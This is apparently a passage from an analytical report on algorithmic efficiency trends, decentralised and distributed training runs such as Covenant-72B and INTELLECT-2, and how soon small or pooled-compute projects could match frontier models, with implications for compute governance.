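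For a small project that wants to know how soon it can match a leading model, catch-up is the relevant measure, and the teacher model's compute doesn't count because another developer supplied it. But distillation only helps a follower reach capabilities that a stronger model already has. It also requires access to that model or its outputs, so catch-up would probably slow down if leading developers restricted both.

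Better data may explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term is misleading because it covers everything that compute does not explain. Since 2019, developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and partly synthetic text. They also spend billions of dollars on data, while model designs have changed much less. Ho makes a similar point about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two algorithms are not radically different.

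Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the role of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained each combination from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest dataset reduced the necessary compute 12-fold and the newest recipe 3.7-fold. Going from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate improvements.

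The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, so the result gives a rough idea of how much cheaper it has become to match that model. GPT-2 cost about $25,000 to $50,000 to train, according to a weakly sourced figure that Gundlach and colleagues use in *Meek Models*. If Patel and Han's rate applied to the whole run and chips improved 1.4-fold a year, the cost would have fallen by a combined factor of 2.2 a year, and an equally good model would have cost about $220 to $440 in 2025. At the 2.8-fold annual rate that *Meek Models* assumes for algorithms, it would have cost $7 to $14. These estimates differ about 30-fold after six years. GPT-2 was a larger run than any in the experiment, so its true saving may lie between the two.

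The table below shows how long a 1,000-fold gap in compute would take to close at each rate if the smaller developer's compute did not grow.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly factor | Stated range | Years to close the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | Experiments with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 15 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 6.3 |
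| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks, without distilled models | 6 | 1–50 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 | 3.0 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up on a benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16 | not given | 2.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same data | 60 | not given | 1.7 |

Patel and Han's narrow range reflects only the noise in their experiments, not the uncertainty about whether the same gains hold for larger models, other benchmarks or other kinds of data. They did not test synthetic data, for example, or reinforcement learning, which they credit with much of the progress of the past two years.

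### Gains that appear only at large scale

Applying one of these rates to a run of a different size assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at both sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that this assumption is wrong. The researchers tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by combining its component improvements, but most of the gain did not appear at small scale.

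The experiments used a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each experiment, called an ablation, replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain came from the current placement of normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, which made training 1.87 times as efficient. A newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of representing word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output, by 1.17. Changes to the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment made a difference of less than 5%.

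These gains overlapped too. Multiplied together, they come to a factor of 21.7, including the gain from replacing the LSTM (the type of network common before the Transformer), but the measured total was 7.9. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better datasets and better ways of dividing text into tokens raises that figure to about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

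The explanation that Gundlach and colleagues propose is that some methods save a larger proportion of compute as runs get bigger. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the loss above its floor as a constant times C^(−α). The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs less compute by a factor that grows as

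C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute (C) nearly doubles the saving, from about 7-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP to about 340-fold at 10²² FLOP on the fitted curves. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements saved nearly the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

The other scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into parameters. The 2022 Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues recommended scaling parameters and data together, which is now the usual advice. Following the earlier advice wastes little compute in small runs but a lot in large ones. For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, switching to the newer advice cut the compute needed by a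 factor of 3.7.

At that scale, the gains since 2012 total 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that a decade of hardware improvement would bring. The paper concludes that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets much more than those with small budgets.

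The main weakness is the small scale of the experiments. The final runs took three days on eight older-generation chips, and the results for 2023 depend on extrapolating the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning. The study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything else introduced after 2023.

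*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless says it has been conclusively shown that past progress was biased toward large scales. It illustrates the extreme case with a model in which better algorithms improve capabilities only if the developer also has enough compute to use them. "Conclusively" is too strong for a result that depends on such a long extrapolation. Ho gives the finding considerable weight but notes that it does not easily explain why capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely cause. Ho and colleagues had already acknowledged that their own figure of 6-fold a year assumes equal gains at every scale, which they lacked the data to test.

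Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the paper may understate the effect. The paper treats mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two later studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. Reinforcement learning may also work poorly on models below a certain size, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can strengthen its successes, though Forethought considers the evidence for this suggestive at best.

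Forethought also calculated what the paper implies for a developer whose compute stays constant, apparently using an earlier version of the paper with somewhat higher totals. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency improved 155-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 13 months, compared with about every 7 months along the rising compute frontier. Nearly all of the improvement at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so a developer who already used Transformers gained far less.

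The largest decentralised runs, however, use around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the scale at which the paper estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold, and their developers already use Transformers and the corrected balance of parameters and data. For these runs, it matters whether newer methods save much more compute at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²³. If a new method scaled as the Transformer did, a run 1,000 times smaller than the leader's would get about a seventh of the leader's saving. Nobody has published experiments at those sizes that could settle the question.

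Scale-dependence is also a serious problem for rates derived from ever-larger runs, because some of the apparent progress may come from using the same method with more compute. It is less of a problem for catch-up estimates, which are based on models that reached a given score with less compute. Catch-up estimates have many other faults, but an old method working better at large scale is not enough reason for a small developer to dismiss them. A reasonable reading is that progress for decentralised runs is faster than the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han found in tiny models, and probably slower than MIRI's 60-fold.

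### How far the fall could go

The fastest rates cannot continue for long. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, training a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10¹⁸ FLOP in five years, which is less than many of Patel and Han's experimental models took. At 3-fold a year, it would still take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of the measurements span only a few years, and for some levels of capability only a few months, so they are weak evidence of where the decline would stop.

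Gains from filtering data are limited, because filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are different selections from the same collection of web pages. Filtering may also help small models more than large ones, because a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text. Synthetic data could get around the limit of a fixed collection, but Patel and Han did not test how well it works. If most gains come from rare changes such as the Transformer, progress may be uneven, with long periods of small refinements between sudden falls in the compute needed. An average yearly rate would then be a poor guide to when the next fall will come.

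A comparison with the human brain suggests that the fall could in principle go a long way. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. A person reaches adult competence within about 30 years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds, which gives

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

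That is about twice the training compute of Covenant-72B. Ajeya Cotra used a human lifetime as one of several reference points in her forecast of when developers could afford to train transformative AI. People who expect small training runs to become dangerous can use the human-lifetime reference point more simply, as evidence that general intelligence does not inherently require 10²⁶ FLOP of learning.

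The calculation shows much less than that, because Carlsmith estimated only the computing power needed to match what a brain does given the right software, and left open how anyone would find that software. The 10²⁴ FLOP also exclude the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the structure of a newborn's brain. Children learn by acting in the world and from people who correct them, which is very different from predicting text. The estimate for the brain is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so the total could be far higher or lower.

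Even if a method as efficient as the brain is possible, the comparison does not show when anyone might discover it. Researchers cannot estimate a date by extending the measured trends down to 10²⁴ FLOP, because those trends describe how quickly developers reduced the compute needed for existing capabilities. No model has yet shown the full range of an adult's abilities with any amount of compute, so there is no starting point from which to measure the decline. A model might also help cause severe harm with much less training compute than the lifetime figure, because it would need only some human abilities, not everything a brain learns.

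## Distributed training runs so far and where they could lead

Even as compute requirements fall, the organisers of a distributed project still have to find chips, keep them working together for weeks or months, and know how to train a good model on them. As of October 2026, the largest training run over the internet that had been documented from start to finish was still Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. It performs much like a 2023 model on standard tests, which is hard to reconcile with the faster rates of efficiency improvement.

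### The completed runs

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved only; up to 14 sites with 112 chips | 32.7% |
| Protocol Model 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | – | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ | – | – |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved only | 24.2% |
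| Covenant-72B | September 2025 to March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open; at least 70, up to 20 at once | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | Mid-2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | Open; 330 machines over the run | – |

The totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the formula C = 6ND. For Protocol Model 8B, an early model from Pluralis, Epoch AI gives only a range that also covers two other runs. Lidin and colleagues tested the three models that have an MMLU score the same way, with no worked examples in the prompt. Each MMLU question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

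Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 (Clark, *Import AI 409*, 2025). Consilience, from the start-up Nous Research, used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and did no better than guessing on MMLU. The comparison is partly unfair to Consilience, because Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from its first run, while the project was still under way. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer a distributed model's ability from the amount of compute used to train it.

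Anyone with the right hardware could join Covenant-72B. The project's own post, Templar's *Checkpoint One*, says the run began on 12 September and aimed for at least 1.2 trillion tokens. It ended slightly short of that target, and Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule because fewer participants were active than planned. At least 70 took part at some point, but the system accepted at most 20 updates per round and averaged 16.9. With eight B200 chips per participant, that average amounts to about 135 chips at a time. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the price of eight B200s at about $50 an hour and concludes that almost nobody can afford to join. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, is developing a rival method, but the objection seems fair.

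The published settings also imply that the network ran at roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. In a full round, 20 participants each took 30 steps, processing 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, for a total of about 236 million tokens. Training on that many tokens takes 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND formula, and a round lasted about 21 minutes.

Under data parallelism, each participant needs enough memory for the whole model. To use cheaper machines, Pluralis instead split the model's layers into seven consecutive stages and gave each machine only one, a method called pipeline parallelism (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). A coordinating program sends a small batch of text through one machine per stage, then sends the corrections back along the same path. If a machine drops out, the program routes the next batch through another machine that holds the same stage. Machines with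 the same stage average a small fraction of their parameters in the background, so none has to stop and wait.

The obstacle to this method is the very large size of the intermediate results passed between stages. Avraham and colleagues compressed them about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, machines joined the network 669 times and left 607 times, but it still processed about 170,000 tokens per second, mostly on consumer graphics cards. Per unit of available computing power, the network was 63% as efficient as a set of H100 chips in a data centre, and the model's final loss was close to that of a centralised reference run.

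Avraham and colleagues expect larger models to be easier to train this way. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that crosses between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within each stage, so the machines need half as much bandwidth for the same amount of work. The advantage shrinks if a larger model also needs more stages, because each batch then passes between stages more times. The argument is sensible, but the evidence for the compression comes from only two model sizes, 1 billion and 8.6 billion parameters. Training on consumer hardware is also still slow. By the same formula as before, Pluralis-8B ran at about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a ninth of Covenant's speed.

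The Pluralis network was also more centralized than its design might suggest. A central service called the Authorizer decided which machines could join, checked that they ran unmodified software, and assigned them to stages. Machines had to renew their credentials with it during the run, and Pluralis's services saved copies of the model. The company could therefore probably have stopped this run at any time, which would not be true of the network that co-author Long described in his earlier paper on the no-off problem.

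### Announcements of larger models

Several groups have announced models with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but training compute also depends on the number of tokens. Macrocosmos trained the 100-billion-parameter Orion-100B on just 1.1 billion tokens and stopped after about two days because of the cost. That comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. The company rented all 48 chips itself, in five American data centres, so the run was distributed but not decentralised.

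Cruz presents Orion as a demonstration that the system works, not as a finished model. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of equivalent chips in one place. But the network processed only about 9,000 tokens per second, so it would need almost four years to process Covenant's 1.1 trillion. Opening such a network to strangers is harder still. When Macrocosmos launched a public 15-billion-parameter run in June 2025, it collapsed almost immediately from overload and deliberate attacks.

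0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile, and calls it the largest decentralised model on record. That ranking is based on parameter count, which does not show how much training the model received. In March 2026 the company announced that it had started training the model again and promised to publish the parameters, checkpoints and test results this time, but the record is unconfirmed until it does.

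The boldest plan was to train a trillion-parameter model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency. Bittensor consists of "subnets" with different tasks, and Subnet 3 had produced Covenant-72B. Covenant AI, the company behind that model, left in April 2026 after its founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of controlling the network centrally. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reports that the remaining community, under the new name Teutonic, planned to train the trillion-parameter model in mid-to-late May. The subnet's new leader had made the same promise in a message that TAO Daily quoted.

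The schedule was never realistic for a conventional model of that size. With the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Covenant-72B, such a model would take about 190 times as much compute, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Covenant network would have needed 37 years at full speed to train it. A mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters would need much less compute, but reaching a trillion parameters would then be much less impressive.

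Subnet 3 did finish a far smaller model. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes this model, which has 8.6 billion parameters and came out of a 70-day competition between June and August 2026. Contributors took the best current version, trained it further however they liked, and submitted the result. A submission replaced the current version only if it predicted text measurably better on a shared sample, which happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts. This is closer to a relay than to joint training, since each contributor worked alone and passed on a complete model.

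The next project was a model with 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of them active on each token. According to a copy of its description that the user greyAll posted as *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, its weights were still random numbers in late August, and pre-training had not begun. The model will have to process about 11 trillion tokens to equal Covenant's compute. At Bittensor's conference in late September, another team announced an 8-billion-parameter run that it said had cost $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). The trillion-parameter run is unconfirmed, and there is little reason to believe it took place.

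### Covenant-72B as a test of the efficiency rates

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and came out in March 2023, three years before Covenant-72B. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching GPT-4 should have taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by March 2026. Counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, gives about 4 × 10²³. Covenant-72B's training compute lies between these two figures, so at this rate it should have been enough to train a model roughly as good as GPT-4.

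The result was nowhere near that. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, and the chat version of Covenant-72B scored 67.4% with the same number. A much closer match is Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. Without examples it scored 65.6%, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B. Its training took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

so Covenant needed 1.75 times less compute to do about equally well, some 2.7 years later. The implied rate of progress is

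g = 1.75^(1/2.7) ≈ 1.2

a year. At a threefold rate, a run of about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of Covenant's, would have been enough.

Some of the shortfall may come from spreading the work over many sites. Epoch AI estimates that training across eight sites wastes about a third of the compute. Extending that estimate to 17 sites implies that the compute's value falls by a factor of about 1.7. Correcting for this raises the implied rate to 1.5 a year, close to what Patel and Han found in very small models.

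Other comparisons suggest that distribution was not the main problem. LLM360 trained K2 in an ordinary data centre and released it in 2024. The model has 65 billion parameters and took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, slightly more compute than Covenant. It scored 65.5% on MMLU. K2 did better than Covenant on four other tests, mostly of common sense, but worse on two sets of school science questions. Epoch AI also rates INTELLECT-1 about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that used similar compute.

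A more likely explanation is that efficiency gains depend on data and know-how that developers don't all get at the same time. Covenant-72B has a standard design in the style of Llama 3, without mixture-of-experts layers. About 99% of its training tokens came from a public collection of filtered web text, and it was not trained with reinforcement learning. For the last 14 billion tokens, its developers used a better mixture of instructions, code, mathematics and synthetic text, which improved results on harder tasks but slightly worsened some easier ones. The measured trends follow the developers who reached a capability with the least compute. A distributed project can improve at the same rate only if it has similar data and people who know how to use it.

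Teutonic-I's reported scores, if genuine, suggest that a better training recipe could close much of the gap. The model has an eighth of Covenant's parameters but reportedly scored 75.3% on MMLU, and 39.4% on a set of mathematics problems on which Covenant scored 20.8%. However, dendriteholdings acknowledges that nobody has independently reproduced the scores, and the model's description omits what the training data was and whether anyone checked it for test questions. Contributors chose their own data, which could have included the output of stronger models. The total compute, including the work behind nearly 2,000 failed challenges, is also unknown, so nobody can calculate how efficient the training was.

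The Covenant test does not refute a threefold rate, because it is a single run whose developers wanted to show that strangers could train a large model together, not to get the most capability out of each FLOP. Lidin and colleagues caution that their comparisons are not fully controlled, since the models differ in data, tokenisation, training recipe and number of tokens. The result also depends on the benchmark. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 26.3% on competition mathematics and 64.7% on following instructions, compared with 10.7% and 40.7% for the chat version of Llama-2-70B, so either benchmark would imply faster progress than MMLU does. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the older model scored higher, at 63.2% to 55.0%. The result is good evidence only against assuming that a distributed project will automatically benefit from the industry's average rate of progress.

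### How far pooled compute could grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year by its estimate. The largest runs of any kind had been growing fivefold a year. Epoch calculated that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031, if both trends continued. The 20-fold rate may be somewhat too high, because a 600,000-fold rise at that rate takes only about four and a half years. Over five years, the same rise would be 14-fold a year.

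Epoch does not expect bandwidth to stop this growth. INTELLECT-1 reduced communication in only two simple ways, by exchanging updates once every 100 steps and rounding each number to 8 bits. If its developers had rounded to 4 bits and sent only a quarter of the numbers, they could in theory have trained a model eight times larger. Training it on eight times as much data would have taken 64 times the compute. Letting chips keep working during the exchange might have doubled the model's size, for another fourfold increase in compute. Covenant-72B has since shown that much heavier compression works in a real run, so Epoch's optimism about bandwidth looks justified.

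The supply of chips is much less certain. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips at the time, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. Many of the rest may be idle for long periods, but their owners would need a reason to lend them to a shared project. Epoch therefore looked at how much computing power earlier decentralised projects had attracted.

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, partly for drug research. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Over 100 days this would amount to

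(2.43 × 10¹⁸) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about enough to train GPT-4. Bitcoin is the more generous comparison. Its miners own some $30 billion of equipment, and Epoch estimates that the same money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these two cases Epoch concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough to keep up the current pace for three to six years.

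Folding@home and Bitcoin mining are only loose analogies for distributed training. Folding@home could give each volunteer a separate piece of work, whereas machines that train a model together must keep exchanging results. Bitcoin mining chips cannot train a language model, so the Bitcoin comparison is useful only for judging how much money a decentralised network can attract. Miners also receive a currency they can sell immediately, while contributors to a training run usually earn either a new and volatile token or a share in a model that may never make money.

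One of Epoch's figures also seems to be wrong. Epoch puts the speed of the Templar network, which was then training Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply 8 × 10¹⁶, or nearly 4,000 times slower. This lower figure fits Epoch's other numbers better, because Folding@home's peak was 30 times higher than it but less than three times higher than Epoch's figure. There may therefore be as much room to grow as Epoch says, but from a lower starting point.

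A larger network would also waste more of its compute. Epoch's sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites assumes that the 1.5-fold loss at eight sites repeats with every further eightfold increase:

1.5^(ln 10,000 / ln 8) ≈ 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

Covenant-72B had at most 20 contributors per round, so it provides very little evidence about whether this holds for thousands. Developers could keep the number of sites small by making each one larger, but a network of twenty large data centres would be far less decentralised.

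Epoch concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather frontier-level compute this decade, and that even if they did, they would waste enough of it that their models would lag behind the frontier. It still expects better chips and methods to keep them from falling very far behind.

So far in 2026, growth has fallen short of the 20-fold annual rate. Covenant-72B came out 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, which is growth of about fivefold a year. If the largest runs had grown 20-fold a year since INTELLECT-1, one finishing in March 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one finishing in October about 1.5 × 10²⁵. No team has documented a larger run than Covenant-72B since March.

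The record for the largest distributed training run advances in jumps, so a few months without a new one are weak evidence of a slowdown, and one well-funded project could restore the trend. But there are reasons to expect slower growth than before. Growth was easier in 2020, when projects were tiny and could multiply their compute by renting a few more machines. The team with the largest run has since left the network that supported it, and the other groups have spent much of 2026 making their methods work on cheaper hardware at smaller scale.

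### Years to a fixed and a moving target

These rates make it possible to estimate when a distributed run could produce a model as good as one that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a data centre, roughly the scale of Grok 4. Let C₀ be the compute of the largest distributed run today, F the compute that the target model took, r the factor by which distributed runs grow each year, and g the yearly gain in efficiency. The penalty d is how many times more compute a distributed run needs for the same result. The run is large enough when C₀(rg)ᵗ = dF, which gives

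t = ln(dF / C₀) / ln(rg)

With C₀ = 4.8 × 10²³, r = 20, g = 3 and no penalty,

t = ln 1,042 / ln 60 ≈ 6.95 / 4.09 ≈ 1.7 years

If the target is the frontier itself, it moves away by a factor f each year. Efficiency then drops out of the formula, provided that everyone benefits from it equally:

t = ln(dF / C₀) / ln(r / f)

With f = 5 this is 6.95 / 1.39, or about 5 years.

| Target | Growth of distributed runs (r) | Efficiency gain (g) | Penalty (d) | Years from March 2026 |
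| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 5 × 10²⁶ | 20 | 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Fixed | 20 | 3 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Fixed | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Fixed | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Fixed | 1 (no growth) | 3 | 1 | 6.3 |
| Fixed | 1 (no growth) | 1.5 | 1 | 17 |
| Growing fivefold a year | 20 | any | 1 | 5.0 |
| Growing fivefold a year | 20 | any | 6 | 6.3 |
| Growing fivefold a year | 5 | any | 1 | never |

The projection depends heavily on how fast distributed runs grow, which is also its least certain input. If they grow 20-fold a year, a distributed project reaches the fixed target around the end of 2027 and the frontier in 2031. If they grow fivefold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, it reaches the fixed target less than a year later but never gains on the frontier.

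Efficiency is the next most important factor. Whether g is 1.5 or 3 makes little difference if runs keep growing quickly, because most of the progress then comes from extra compute. If runs stop growing, the difference moves the date by more than a decade. The Covenant comparison is a reason to take the lower value of 1.5 seriously for a project that relies on public data and standard designs. With rapid growth, the sixfold penalty adds only about five months to the wait for the fixed target.

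When distributed training reaches parity also depends on how fast the largest training runs grow, which is uncertain. Grok 4 came out about eight months before Covenant-72B. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year in the meantime, the gap in March 2026 was closer to 3,000-fold, and parity was 5.8 years away instead of 5. But OpenAI chose to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which shows that the largest run does not have to grow every year. A pause in growth would bring parity in compute closer without necessarily narrowing the gap in capability.

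A run that reached the fixed target after 1.7 years of growth would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times what Folding@home could have supplied in 100 days at its peak. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the hardware for a distributed run costs about $2 million at 10²⁴ FLOP but nearly $4 billion at 10²⁶. A wealthy company or a government could pay the higher price, but no volunteer network has raised close to that much for AI training. If runs grew 20-fold a year until they reached Folding@home's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then stopped growing, threefold efficiency gains each year would still bring the target within reach after 2.9 years.

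The choice of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows how capable a model must be to help cause severe harm. If a run a tenth that size could produce such a model, the date would be about seven months earlier under rapid growth, and about two years earlier if runs stop growing and only efficiency improves, by a factor of three each year.

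## Post-training open-weight models with little compute

A small group can already download a model about as good as Grok 4, without waiting for a distributed run to produce one. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K2.5. The model scores 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Grok 4 scores 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 86 times less than Grok 4, although Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative.

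Models trained over the internet are far weaker. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1 at about 98 points, and Llama-2-70B, the closest match for Covenant-72B on MMLU, scores 113. According to Kryś and colleagues, the start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by 2025 and aimed to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. An open-weight model reached o3's level of 147.3 points a few weeks after that deadline, but it came from Moonshot rather than one of these start-ups.

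### The delay between closed and open models

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model available and measured the time since the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the best model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

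Under a stricter test, where the open model has to score higher outright, the delay grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with 151.6 points, more than GPT-5's 150.0 but less than the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and because companies sometimes hold back their best closed models.

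*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds a similar figure using a different index. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But this method measures the delay on the day an open model comes out, and the delay then grows until the next release. Later estimates of the delay for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about 7 months for visual reasoning, based on a September 2026 test on assembling IKEA furniture, and 6 to 7 months for cyber tasks. Four to seven months seems a fair range for 2026.

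People increasingly use open models for real work, though benchmarks might still overstate what these models can do. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, claims that nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

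This approach depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models. If they stopped, existing copies would still work, but the best open model would fall another month behind the frontier each month. That would almost at once reduce the risk of harms that depend on how far attackers are behind defenders, but it would reduce the risk of harms that require a fixed level of capability only if no published model had already reached that level.

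Distributed pre-training would be a slow replacement. Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If distributed runs keep growing fivefold a year, one will use that much compute around October 2027, and Covenant's test scores suggest the resulting model would be worse than Kimi.

### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware

Reinforcement learning needs little communication because each machine can generate and score answers on its own, then send back only the text and scores. If a thousand machines together generated 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens each, the text would total roughly 160 megabytes, far less than a single copy of a large model.

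Generating answers also takes less memory than training. Kryś and colleagues note that one Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They add that the model may make 1,000 passes to generate text for every pass that adjusts its parameters.

The figure of 1,000 overstates how much of the arithmetic can move to scattered machines. A model needs a separate pass for every token it writes and only one pass to learn from a whole answer, but Epoch AI points out that learning from an answer takes about twice as many FLOP as writing it. Writing still takes the chips longer, because they spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Writing's share grows further if a project discards answers that teach the model nothing.

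### INTELLECT-2

The main test of this idea is a run by Prime Intellect, which Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe as the first globally distributed reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-parameter model. They started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and collected 285,000 problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a program could check. They also filtered out problems that were too easy or too hard, because in an earlier experiment a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, had barely improved without this step. Each round of training then went as follows:

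1. A participant's machine asks a central server which round needs answers. A fixed formula assigns its problems, so that it cannot pick easy ones.
2. The machine writes 16 answers to each problem. The whole network supplies 4,096 answers to 256 problems.
3. A program gives each answer 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and subtracts a penalty if the answer misses a requested length.
4. Trusted validators check a sample of the work. Each answer comes with a compressed record of the model's internal state, which they can verify up to 100 times faster than the machine wrote the answer. The network expels machines that fail.
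5. A central cluster compares the answers to each problem and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely.
6. Relay servers send the new parameters, 62 gigabytes in all, to every machine.

The reward for an answer was

r = (1 or 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

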